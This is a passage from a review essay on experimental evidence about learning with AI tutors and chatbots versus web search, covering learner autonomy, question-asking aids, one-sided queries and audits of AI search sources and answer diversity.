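Neither of these experiments measured autonomy directly. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did, using questionnaires before and after two five-week trials in physics classes at a Chinese secondary school. The school banned devices from classrooms, so pupils got all their help on paper.

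In the first trial, pupils reported their homework mistakes, and the software gave two of the three groups the same problems again two and seven days later. One of these groups also got AI hints that withheld answers and formulas, along with a separate booklet of the workbook's solutions to use as a last resort. The other got the solutions without the hints, and the third group got nothing. The system chose both kinds of help.

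In the second trial, pupils asked for help themselves. Those with full control named a problem or topic and said whether they wanted a hint, an explanation or more practice. A second group named the problem, but the software chose the kind of help. A third group got no help. Replies came the next day and again did not include the answers.

The software used a formula to choose the help each pupil received. It added up the pupil's requests, reducing the weight of each by a third for every day that had passed, then added 3 × (2/3)^D, where D is the number of days on which the pupil had asked for anything. A pupil who made four requests today and three yesterday would score 4 + 3 × 2/3 + 3 × (2/3)², or about 7.3. Pupils who scored below 5 got extra problems with hints, and those who scored from 5 to 10 got extra problems only. At 10 or above, the software picked at random between another problem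 and an explanation. Some pupils said they did not know what they would get or how to use it, so the trial is not a fair test of well-chosen help.

#### What the questionnaires asked about

The first trial used 15 questions about self-regulation. The second used a broader questionnaire on learner autonomy, which Murase had developed for people learning English, and which Dai and colleagues adapted for science. It has four parts:

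- **Technical:** whether learners set goals, choose methods and check their own progress.
- **Psychological:** whether they can motivate themselves and reflect on how they learn.
- **Political:** how much freedom they think they have in decisions about their education, and how they see the authority of teachers.
- **Social:** how they learn with other people, including whether they seek support from teachers and classmates.

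The technical and psychological parts largely overlap with self-regulation. All four parts rely on what pupils say about themselves, which may differ from what they do. If using the system made a pupil notice how rarely she planned her work, her score could fall even if her planning had not changed. The questionnaire also did not test whether pupils could spot a false explanation or think of a worthwhile question, which are both parts of intellectual autonomy.

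#### What changed

Dai and colleagues emphasise the differences between high and low achievers, identified from earlier exam marks. In the first trial, pupils in the bottom third scored 0.67 SD higher in the physics exam if they got the AI hints. Self-regulation fell by 0.48 SD among the top third, whose marks did not detectably improve. In the second trial, full control raised the top third's marks by 0.38 SD without a significant fall in their autonomy. The bottom third's autonomy fell by 0.38 SD, and their marks did not improve. The researchers therefore recommend compulsory support for weaker pupils and more freedom for stronger ones.

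These subgroups were very small. Only 121 pupils provided complete data in the first trial, so the top third consisted of 15 pupils with AI hints, 12 with workbook solutions and 14 with neither. With groups this small, an estimate has to be large to reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. The confidence interval for the 0.67 SD gain runs from almost zero to about 1.3 SD.

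A significant result in one group but not in another also does not show that the groups differ. In the second trial, the estimated effect of full control on autonomy was −0.12 SD in the top third and −0.38 SD in the bottom third, but given the published standard errors, a difference of this size could easily be chance. On the technical and psychological questions alone, the top third's estimate was −0.33 SD, close to statistical significance. So the evidence that stronger pupils can take control without losing autonomy is poor. The evidence that they gain more in marks than weaker pupils is better, because the top and bottom thirds differ by 0.57 SD, which is unlikely to be chance.

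Interviews suggest why. Five of six middle and low achievers admitted they had only glanced at the material or not attempted the problems. Stronger pupils worked through the hints, and some made their own notebooks from the feedback sheets.

The AI itself may not have caused the fall in self-regulation in the first trial. Among the top third, pupils who got the workbook's solutions without AI hints reported a fall of 0.97 SD, twice the fall with AI, although the difference was not significant. Perhaps good pupils had their own way of reviewing mistakes, and a compulsory routine displaced it. The workbook version also raised marks in the bottom third by about as much as the AI version, so compulsory review could explain most of that benefit too.

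The result for all 266 pupils in the second trial is more reliable than any of the subgroup results. Full control lowered self-reported autonomy by 0.27 SD, with nearly all of the decline on the technical and psychological questions, and had almost no effect on marks. When the software chose the kind of help, neither autonomy nor marks changed detectably. Heavy dependence does not easily explain the decline, because fewer than half of the pupils with full control ever used the system, and those who did averaged nine requests in five weeks. About 29 per cent of the pupils who joined the trial are missing from the results. The decline is an early warning that on-demand help can weaken self-regulation even when it withholds answers, but the finding needs replication with a test of what learners actually do.

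### Teaching people to ask

Learners might keep control and use it better if someone taught them how. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested this with about 300 econometrics students at a Chilean university. The students could use, as they pleased, a version of ChatGPT built on the course's lecture notes, problem sets and past exams.

Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students got emails encouraging them to use the assistant. The emails raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points but hardly changed marks (0.05 SD). Before the final exam, Gallegos emailed a new random half of the students advice to work step by step with the assistant, have it set practice questions and give feedback, and check its answers. Students who got this advice scored about 0.21 SD higher and were 13 percentage points more likely to pass. The business students' exam had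 both written and multiple-choice questions, and their whole gain came from the written ones.

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, but the advice also raised the share of students using the assistant by 11 percentage points, and setting oneself practice questions is good advice with or without AI. The two estimates, 0.05 and 0.21 SD, are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance. The trial's first registration with the American Economic Association (Gallegos, 2025) covered only the encouragement emails and the midterm. Gallegos added the guidance emails in March, after the final exam (*Teaching Econometrics with AI*, Gallegos, 2026). Unless the study's other registration, with the Center for Open Science, had already covered them, readers cannot tell whether Gallegos chose the analysis beforehand. The emails were cheap and probably helped, but it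 is uncertain how much of the benefit came from better use of AI.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of students in a statistics course in Tehran. One had no AI, one used GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same model with training and weekly reminders about asking for reasoning and hints. In an unaided exam two weeks after the last quiz, the guided group averaged 70 out of 100, and the other two groups each averaged 56. This evidence is weak because the researchers balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random, and analysed only 37 of the 50 they had assigned. They also moved four students between the two AI groups according to how they had used the model, so the "guided" group includes some people who already asked good questions. Even after these moves, the difference in exam scores was not statistically significant.

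In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) build the advice into the chat window. They began by recording 44 students who were learning web programming with a chatbot. Fewer than a quarter of the students' questions specified both what they needed to know and what kind of help they wanted. Students also rated how specific their questions were, but these ratings had no clear relation to how specific the questions actually were. When students asked for a particular kind of help, the chatbot added other kinds about two-thirds of the time. A learner can therefore ask for a hint and still get the solution, so deciding when to ask gives her only partial control over the help she receives.

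HelpCoach rates each question before the student sends it. If the question is vague, HelpCoach shows her a template with relevant topics and kinds of help, such as a hint, an example or a check of her work. With it, the bookkeeper might turn "I don't get this" into "Give me a hint about why I multiply price rises instead of adding them." The template stops appearing once her first drafts are specific enough, and she can skip it at any time.

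In an experiment, 40 students received some training in asking questions, and half of them then used HelpCoach. By the second task, 65 per cent of first drafts were specific with HelpCoach and 34 per cent without it. Both groups learnt about the same amount at first. A week later, students who had used HelpCoach were still 1.9 points above their starting score on a six-question test, while the others were 0.3 points above theirs.

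This is a very large difference (1.10 SD), but its size is uncertain because only 17 students from the HelpCoach group and 13 from the other returned for that test. In the final task, when HelpCoach was unavailable, its former users asked specific questions 44 per cent of the time and the others 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Their self-reported self-regulation did not improve detectably either. There is therefore better evidence that HelpCoach helps people remember what they studied than that it teaches them to ask good questions without it.

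### Why the results differ

The chess and Berlin experiments both gave some learners more control but differed in almost every other respect. The second physics trial was between them in length.

| | Chess players | Berlin students | Physics pupils with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 25 minutes | 5 weeks |
| Task | Playing games | Reading a text | Homework and revision |
| Help on request | The best move | Answers about the text | Hints, explanations or practice, a day later |
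| Comparison group | Automatic alerts | Tutor after 10 minutes, or no tutor | No help |
| Could do less work? | Yes | Could not leave early | Yes |
| Effect of more control | Much less improvement | Higher test scores | Little change in marks, lower self-reported autonomy |

The kind of help is probably the most important difference. The chess players were practising how to find a good move, and the button found one for them. The Berlin students had no exercises for their tutor to do, and it did not have the test questions. It could save them some reading, but they still had to understand and remember what it told them. Liu and colleagues also found that adults who had mainly asked for answers performed worst without help.

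The studies also used different comparison groups. Fischer and colleagues withheld the tutor for ten minutes, whether or not a student was stuck, and then gave her full control of it. The chess software gave its alerts when thinking harder was likely to help. It is quite possible that a well-timed alert works better than a button and that a button works better than a fixed delay, in which case the results do not conflict.

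Learners' freedom to do less could explain much of the rest. The chess players could make each game easier and also play fewer games. In Berlin, learners put any time the tutor saved back into the same seven pages. Contractor and Reyes kept students in a laboratory for a fixed period, so the time they saved also went back into the task.

The effect of duration is harder to judge. The chess players more than doubled their requests over 12 weeks, and a 25-minute experiment could not have detected such an increase. The Berlin students might have become just as reliant by the end of a term. But the chess players were already asking for about five moves per game in the first week, so they did not take long to start relying on help.

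Differences in motivation probably don't explain the conflict between these results. The chess players had chosen their subject and most of the Berlin students had not, so motivation alone should have made the chess players better at using their freedom. Prior knowledge does not explain the conflict either. Skill did not protect the chess players, the Berlin tutor seemed to help less knowledgeable students more, and in physics the strongest pupils gained most from full control.

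Researchers could settle the matter by running the chess experiment with four groups, giving either alerts or solutions and letting either the player or the software choose when. If solutions did harm regardless of who chose the moment, and alerts did not, the harm would come from the answers rather than the learner's control. Until someone runs that experiment, the existing trials support different advice for different activities. The bookkeeper can probably keep her tutor open while she reads a chapter on inflation and ask about whatever confuses her. When she does the exercises, she has more reason to attempt each one before asking for anything, and to ask for a hint before the answer.

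She would have to enforce this herself. Poulidis and his colleagues recommend that developers limit requests or make learners wait for help, but a self-taught adult can switch to another assistant without such limits. None of these experiments tested limits that learners set for themselves, although 40 per cent of the chess players said they would rather have no tips, which suggests that some people would want such limits.

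## Experiments on how people search and what they find

With ordinary web search, the bookkeeper would type a few words about inflation, choose from a page of links and work out how the articles fit together. An AI tutor chooses and combines the material for her, so she only has to read the result and think of the next question. She might use the time she saves to explore further, or stop sooner and ask only about what she already has in mind.

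### Summaries and links

The marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran the largest comparison. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In most of them, people researched an everyday topic using either AI summaries or web links and then wrote advice for a friend. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the first experiment had 1,104 participants, recruited through Prolific. These participants imagined a friend who wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and they used ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked.

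People who used AI summaries spent less time learning than people who searched the web, reported learning fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and less factual. Readers who did not know which tool the writers had used found it less informative and were less likely to follow it. The summary users' texts also resembled one another more than the web searchers' texts did.

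Melumad and Yun also tested whether ChatGPT had simply given people less varied information. They let 1,979 people type one query each but gave them all the same gardening results, either as linked web pages or as a summary in ChatGPT's style. A third experiment kept everyone on Google and compared its ordinary links with AI Overview, the summary Google places above them. The summaries still led to thinner advice, so differences in content or between the companies' products cannot fully explain the result. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad attributes it to "friction", arguing that people understand a topic better because they have had to open links, read the pages and reconcile the information in them.

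Adding links to the summaries did not solve the problem. In another experiment, participants used a version of GPT that supplied live web links with its answers, but they had little motivation to open the sources once they had read the summary.

According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers judged whether knowledge was "shallow" from participants' own reports, human ratings and text-analysis software. These measure depth only indirectly, because a participant can know more than she bothers to write, especially if she thinks her friend could ask the same chatbot. The results are therefore stronger evidence of lower effort among people who read summaries than of poorer understanding.

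They also stopped sooner, as did the students who used ChatGPT to prepare a talk in Barcaui's experiment. When Contractor and Reyes gave all their students the same 35 minutes, those with access to AI scored higher on the test. Summaries may do much of their harm by making people feel they have finished.

Participants had little reason to continue after the first good answer, because their pay did not depend on their advice and the friend they were advising was imaginary. However, Hedrih notes that later experiments found the same pattern on topics that mattered to participants personally. Most adults also know something about gardening or healthy living already, and can give passable advice after reading one summary. The bookkeeper would probably ask more questions about inflation. In everyday use, AI summaries need not replace browsing. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues,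 2026) found that people visited a broader set of websites after adopting language models.

### Satisfaction and test scores

Smaller experiments have tested knowledge more directly. Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues, in *From Search to Dialogue*, asked 120 adults to learn about the Omo River in Ethiopia and the okapi, a relative of the giraffe. They studied one topic with ChatGPT and the other with Google, for at least five minutes each, and took a 15-question quiz after each session. They rated ChatGPT better to use (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for Google) and more satisfying to learn with (5.88 compared with 5.47).

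The quiz scores do not support the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT also improved learning. The correlation between using ChatGPT and the number of correct answers was −0.05, which slightly favours Google and could easily be chance. The researchers instead base their conclusion on a chain of associations: people liked ChatGPT more, people who liked their tool chose "I don't know" less often, and people who chose it less often got more answers right. The last association is partly built into the quiz, because "I don't know" is never a correct answer. The experiment is better evidence that learners can prefer a tool without learning more from it.

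*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) reports results more favourable to Google. People who had used ChatGPT scored lower on a knowledge test than those who had used Google, but this is weak evidence because the reported p-value of 0.069 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. The ChatGPT group did significantly worse on a question about interpreting a nutrition label, on which the groups had not differed significantly beforehand. A single question proves little, but this one required people to apply what they had learnt, which is closer to deep understanding than recalling a fact is. Participants also explored less with ChatGPT, and one complained that it "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat".

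Conversation might still help by leading learners to ask better questions. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*. Twenty university students had ten minutes to learn how the internet works and ten to learn how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. They wrote an essay before and after each session, and could consult their notes for the later essay. Two science teachers graded the essays without knowing which tool the student had used.

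The students wrote about 10 words per message to ChatGPT, compared with 5 per Google search, and used a more varied vocabulary with ChatGPT. Divekar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students were more aware of gaps in their knowledge. But most of the difference in what students typed came from instructions about the answer, such as making it simpler or turning it into an essay. When the researchers sorted the messages into categories, "how" and "why" questions made up about 36 per cent of the labels with ChatGPT and 42 per cent with Google.

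Essays improved by similar amounts with both tools. ChatGPT essays scored higher for accuracy (4.08 out of 5 compared with 3.60), but not on the other six measures, which included depth and breadth. With seven comparisons, one difference could be due to chance, and 20 students may have been too few to detect a moderate difference on the other measures. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes Melumad and Yun's result. Students also had less opportunity to stop early because the time slots were fixed, although many did not use the full ten minutes.

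### Questions that lean one way

What people learn from an assistant depends on what they ask it, and they may ask more one-sided questions in a conversation than in a search box. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested this with 115 Americans who researched universal health care, student debt or funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. Participants used a web search page, a chatbot running GPT-4, or the same chatbot with references. For each topic, all three drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

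The researchers took the percentage of a person's queries that favoured her existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. Three queries for and two against would score 60 − 40 = 20. The average score was 1.5 with web search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave references. People made only three or four queries each, so a score of 15 means about half a query more for their existing view than against it.

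People using the search page could also favour their own side by choosing which links to open. They opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not. The difference is about 15 per cent of those clicks, close to the chatbot users' bias in queries. Web searchers may therefore have been selective mainly in choosing links, whereas chatbot users had fewer links to choose from and showed their preferences in their questions. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that search led to much more balanced inquiry.

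Attitudes hardly changed with any of the tools, and essays were equally one-sided. But when participants then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web search users. This is some evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can make people less receptive to the other side, even if it does not change their position.

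A second experiment tested chatbots that leaned either towards or against the user's views. It compared 148 new participants, who used these chatbots, with 75 people from the first experiment, who had used the neutral one. The bias in queries rose from 16 with the neutral chatbot to 43 with a supportive one, or about one and a half extra queries for the person's own side. One participant wrote, "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities."

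People did not rate an agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than a neutral one, but they did notice when a chatbot opposed them. This is a problem for Lange's advice to be more cautious where a system shows bias, because learners are least likely to notice a bias they share. The opposing chatbot did not make people ask more balanced questions, although their essays tended to be less one-sided.

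The model dates from June 2023, and current assistants may handle one-sided questions better, but a user's assumptions can still mislead them. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI systems, including models as recent as GPT-5.6, without human participants. Planting a wrong hypothesis before a search lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the size of the effect varied greatly. A correct suggestion generally improved accuracy, so a beginner, who has more wrong ideas to suggest, is at greater risk.

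### From a belief to a query and back

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, followed this process in more detail. They ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants, using Google, ChatGPT and search tools of their own. Their main example, the health effects of caffeine, works as follows:

1. **Belief.** Somebody suspects that caffeine is bad for her.
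2. **Query.** She searches for "caffeine health risks", without meaning to exclude the benefits.
3. **Results.** The search engine ranks pages by how well they match her words, so she mostly gets pages about risks.
4. **New belief.** She reads them and concludes that caffeine is harmful, as she had suspected.

To test whether people's beliefs affect their search terms, the researchers asked 768 people for their opinions on six topics and then for a search term on each. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34 per cent of the terms favoured one side. People's opinions only weakly predicted which side their terms favoured, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of this second group said they were trying to confirm what they believed, so people can slant a search while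 sincerely wanting to learn.

For the remaining steps, the researchers assigned search terms at random. After searching Google for caffeine's benefits, people rated its health effects at an average of 5.06 on a seven-point scale, where higher is better. The average was 3.51 after a search for risks and 4.43 after a search for both. The words in the query alone might have influenced people, so the researchers showed another 251 people identical balanced results and varied only the query that had supposedly produced them. Beliefs did not differ between these groups, which suggests that the search results had changed people's minds in the earlier experiment.

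A slanted search can also affect what people do. In a laboratory study of 346 undergraduates, 52 per cent of those assigned to search for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those assigned to search for risks.

Chatbots produced a similar pattern. The researchers showed 774 people replies from GPT-3.5 to one of two opposite queries. Participants' opinions on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about 0.5 SD depending on the query. The replies acknowledged the other side in a brief caveat at the end, but this was evidently not enough to cancel the slant of the question.

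These experiments show how much a one-sided query can matter, but most people's queries were not one-sided. A study that followed 751 people through the whole process gives a better idea of the typical effect. According to its estimates, two people who began 2 points apart on caffeine would end up about 1.3 points apart after searching in their own words. If both had searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead, they would have ended up 1.1 points apart. Narrow queries therefore preserved some of the disagreement, but most of it remained even with balanced results.

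A beginner's starting belief may be little more than the first explanation she heard. The bookkeeper who asks why government spending caused inflation may have no strong opinion, but she could still spend an evening learning about only that cause.

### Broader answers or more careful users

People who know about this problem might try to correct for it. Leung and Urminsky tested two ways of getting users to do so and several ways of changing the search results.

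| What the researchers changed | People | Topic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked users to search again | 130 | Caffeine | Final beliefs remained closely tied to initial ones |
| Asked users beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs | 431 | Caffeine | Gap between "benefits" and "risks" searchers fell from 1.67 to 0.87 points |
| Replaced users' results with balanced ones | 770 | Age and thinking ability | Average belief rose from 3.28 to 3.88 |
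| Mixed balanced results with users' own | 193 | Caffeine | Average belief rose from 4.22 to 4.72 |
| Told a chatbot to cover several perspectives | 793 | Age and thinking ability | Average belief was 3.98, compared with 3.40 for a chatbot told to be relevant and accurate |

A second search did not help, probably because people brought the same assumptions to it. Asking them to imagine the opposite query roughly halved the gap. But users have to remember to do this and then guess what they would have found, which is hardest for someone new to the subject.

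Broadening the search results doesn't require foresight or knowledge from the user. It worked because people mostly took the other side's evidence into account once they saw it. They were more biased in what they looked for than in how they judged what they found. In Nguyen's terms, they were in a bubble rather than an echo chamber. Sharma and colleagues' opposing chatbot fits this explanation, since it made essays somewhat less one-sided without changing the questions people asked.

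The chatbot experiment is the most relevant to AI tutors. Both versions answered the person's own question in about 250 words, and people found them equally useful and relevant. Beliefs differed by about 0.4 SD between the two versions. A developer could therefore broaden the answers with a short instruction, without making them longer or less popular. A self-taught learner could put the same request in her standing instructions, so she would not have to remember to ask each time.

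Leung and Urminsky never compared prompting users with broadening results in the same experiment, so the advantage of broadening is less certain than it might appear from the table. They also measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether the beliefs became more accurate. Balanced results raised people's opinion of older people's thinking because their own searches had tended to return results about decline. If the evidence on a question strongly favours one side, giving both sides equal space would mislead people. An assistant that always lists pros and cons could leave the bookkeeper thinking that economists are evenly split on questions where most agree.

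A balanced answer also does not necessarily expand the range of topics the bookkeeper studies. These experiments exposed people to a wider range of views on a question they had already asked. She also needs to discover questions that have not occurred to her, such as how statisticians decide what goes into a price index.

### Assistants that ask the questions

Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, designed Co-STORM for this purpose. Several AI agents discuss a topic and ask each other questions while the learner follows the conversation and joins in to redirect it. The system organises what they find in a mind map as they talk, then writes a report. The researchers modelled Co-STORM on how children learn by listening to parents and teachers. In their human evaluation, 70 per cent of participants preferred Co-STORM to a search engine, and 78 per cent preferred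 it to a chatbot that answered from retrieved documents.

Those preferences are encouraging, because people could have found it tedious to follow a conversation between programs. But they don't necessarily mean that people learned more. Learners in Schätzle and colleagues' experiment also preferred ChatGPT, and they did no better on the quiz. Learners who follow a conversation about good questions may also get little practice forming their own, whereas the children Desvaux and colleagues describe had to make up questions from a cue.

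*Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (Cao, Shigyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for people teaching themselves. Before building it, the researchers observed 26 adults learning about blockchain with a chatbot. The more successful learners tended to ask for elaboration and put information together themselves, while those who struggled often asked little and preferred direct answers. The researchers wanted to help those who struggled without first requiring them to become good at asking questions.

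Their system, CausaDisco, follows each answer with four questions based on Aristotle's four causes, which are four ways of explaining what something is. Applied to inflation, they might produce these:

- **Material cause (what it consists of):** Which prices go into the inflation rate?
- **Formal cause (what defines it):** How does inflation differ from a rise in one price?
- **Efficient cause (what brings it about):** What makes prices start rising faster?
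- **Final cause (what purpose it serves):** Why do central banks aim for some inflation instead of none?

The learner can click on one of the four questions, edit it or ignore them all. CausaDisco also shows the original reading, a map of the main concepts and a tree of the questions she has already asked.

Cao and colleagues tested CausaDisco with 36 adults, all graduates, with an average age of 26. Each person spent 20 minutes learning about non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital asset, and 20 minutes learning about semiotics, the study of signs. Participants used CausaDisco for one topic and their own choice of tools for the other, and took a quiz after each. The order varied between participants.

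| | CausaDisco | Own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with the chatbot | 6.97 | 4.08 |
| Felt they had gained several perspectives (out of 7) | 5.67 | 4.89 |
| Felt they understood in depth (out of 7) | 5.78 | 5.14 |
| Multiple-choice score | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Score for written answers | 5.06 | 4.56 |

People conversed more with CausaDisco and felt that they had learnt more broadly and deeply, but the quiz only weakly supports that feeling. On the multiple-choice questions, which measured breadth of understanding, the CausaDisco average was slightly lower, though the difference could be chance. The written answers, which measured how well people could apply what they knew, were somewhat better with CausaDisco, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. With three questions of each kind, the quiz could easily have missed a real benefit.

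The extra exchanges are also hard to interpret because clicking on a suggested question counts as one. One participant reported learning faster "without having to rack my brain thinking up questions myself". That helps if the aim is to understand tokens in 20 minutes, but it may hinder people who want to get better at directing their own inquiry. Another participant thought that reviewing the tree of past questions led to better questions of their own. The experiment did not test what people would ask without the system, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

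CausaDisco's suggestions may encourage depth more than range. It bases each set on the learner's previous question, so a conversation that starts with mortgages may stay close to that topic for a long time. None of Aristotle's four causes prompts a learner to ask who disagrees with an explanation and why. Cao and colleagues found that the chatbot sometimes assigned questions to the wrong cause, and they note that some causes hardly apply in some subjects. Several participants also found the information limited, because the system worked from one set text.

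A map of the subject may help learners explore a wider range than a list of follow-up questions would. Some evidence comes from *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on choosing live events. People who had only a chat window took longer and were less satisfied with what they found than people who could filter a catalogue. The chat-only group had to guess what was available, and the chatbot's results reflected those guesses. They also spent so much effort on wording their requests that they tended to choose from the top of the list. Having both chat and filters was almost as good as having filters alone.

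Replacing the older model, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 made no significant difference. A better model can give a better answer, but people still have trouble asking for what they don't know exists. Choosing a concert is much simpler than learning economics, where nobody can list every option. Still, a textbook's table of contents can help the bookkeeper in some of the ways filters helped the concertgoers. If she read one before opening her tutor, she could find a whole chapter on measuring prices, a topic she had not thought to ask about.

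## Tests of what the systems say and show

Researchers can audit an AI system without learners by sending it many questions, or one question many times with small changes, and measuring the replies. They could ask a hundred times what causes inflation and count how many answers mention oil, then repeat the test with stored notes about the user. The results show what the system offers but not what a learner does with it. Most audits also send each question in a fresh conversation, whereas someone studying inflation would ask dozens of questions, and each would affect later replies.

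### Where the answers come from

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries on 11 topics to five systems. Two systems ran OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, one with web search and one without. The others were the search service Perplexity running a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews, and Google's ordinary results.

| | GPT, no search | GPT with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity | Ordinary Google |
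|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sources per query | – | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Different websites overall | – | 7,606 | 14,279 | 22,562 | 26,891 |
| Share from social media and forums | – | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% | – |

Ordinary search linked to the most websites, partly because it lists more links. It showed about 26 different websites per 100 links, compared with 36 for Perplexity, 32 for AI Overviews and 22 for GPT with search. This ratio tends to fall as the number of links grows, so it slightly understates the variety of ordinary search. Even so, AI search seems to offer learners less choice mainly because it gives them fewer sources for each question.

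The table also shows that answers contained fewer tentative words when the system searched the web. Huang and colleagues describe this as losing hedges while "preserving confidence language", but words expressing certainty also fell, by 30 per cent from GPT without search to GPT with search, compared with 40 per cent for tentative words. The balance therefore shifted only slightly towards confidence. An answer based on a good source may also need fewer hedges, and the researchers did not check whether the remaining confidence was justified.

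Researchers tested how evenly the AI summaries drew on their sources by splitting each summary into single claims and estimating how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages supported about 5 percentage points more of the summary than the average source did, and social media and forums supported 22 points less. A list of sources can therefore look more varied than the answer above it. The method cannot show whether the forum posts deserved more weight.

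In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and the sources used by Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of 11,500 queries, using data collected in December 2025. They measured overlap by dividing the number of sources two lists shared by the number of distinct sources across both. Overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18; at that level, two lists of nine would share about three pages. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less (0.11), although Google makes both.

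These figures do not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, who found an overlap of 68 per cent between AI Overviews and ordinary results when they compared the 100 websites each system cited most often across all queries. Google's two products can rely on the same popular websites overall and still choose different pages for a particular question.

Ordinary search engines also overlap little with each other. Grossman and colleagues also used a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top of each list. Ordinary Google results scored 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.14 with Bing, in a smaller sample. Someone who switched from Google to Bing would have seen her sources change at least as much as someone who started reading the overviews.

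AI search also relied less on popular websites. The first source came from one of the thousand most popular sites for 53 per cent of queries in ordinary search, 40 per cent in AI Overviews and 33 per cent in Gemini. This could introduce a learner to specialists she would not otherwise find, but both AI systems were less likely to use government and university pages. On queries about politicians, 10.6 per cent of the rated sources in ordinary search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4 per cent in AI Overviews and 15.0 per cent in Gemini.

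Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. The websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, and about 30 per cent of them did not appear on that page. The two audits used different queries, so neither establishes whether AI search generally finds better sources. Xu and colleagues also checked 98,020 claims in the overviews and found that about one in 24 conflicted with the cited pages, an error that a learner would miss without opening the links.

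On debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat to reduce global warming, a third of AI Overviews began with a yes or a no, compared with 6 per cent of Gemini's answers. Many of these responses may have gone on to give both sides. But in Leung and Urminsky's experiments, a short caveat at the end of a slanted reply did not cancel the slant, so the opening may matter more than any balance that follows.

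### How many different answers there are

Different sources can still lead to the same explanation, so other researchers compare the answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times to 25 models. Software converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar two replies were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

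Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores have no proper baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. Pairs of replies in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than the original figures suggest.

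The finding about rivers holds despite this criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team measured how often people would compare time to a river, so we don't know whether the models are more repetitive than a class of students would be.

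Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested requests closer to those a learner might make. They asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. When the researchers asked 100 times for something about a famous physicist, the models named about 6 per cent of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

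Euclid's proof is a good first answer, and a beginner doesn't need 200 proofs. The repetition matters more for convergence, because everyone who asks once gets the same proof. It also matters to a learner who couldn't follow Euclid's and wants another approach. The results are encouraging for that learner. Ten ordinary requests for a well-known member of a profession produced only two to four different valid names on average, but every model produced more when the researchers asked for alternatives in follow-up messages or for several names at once. The bookkeeper can likewise ask, "What other explanations do economists give?" even if she has never heard of the other theories of inflation.

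#### Models compared with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with the web. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests. They then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

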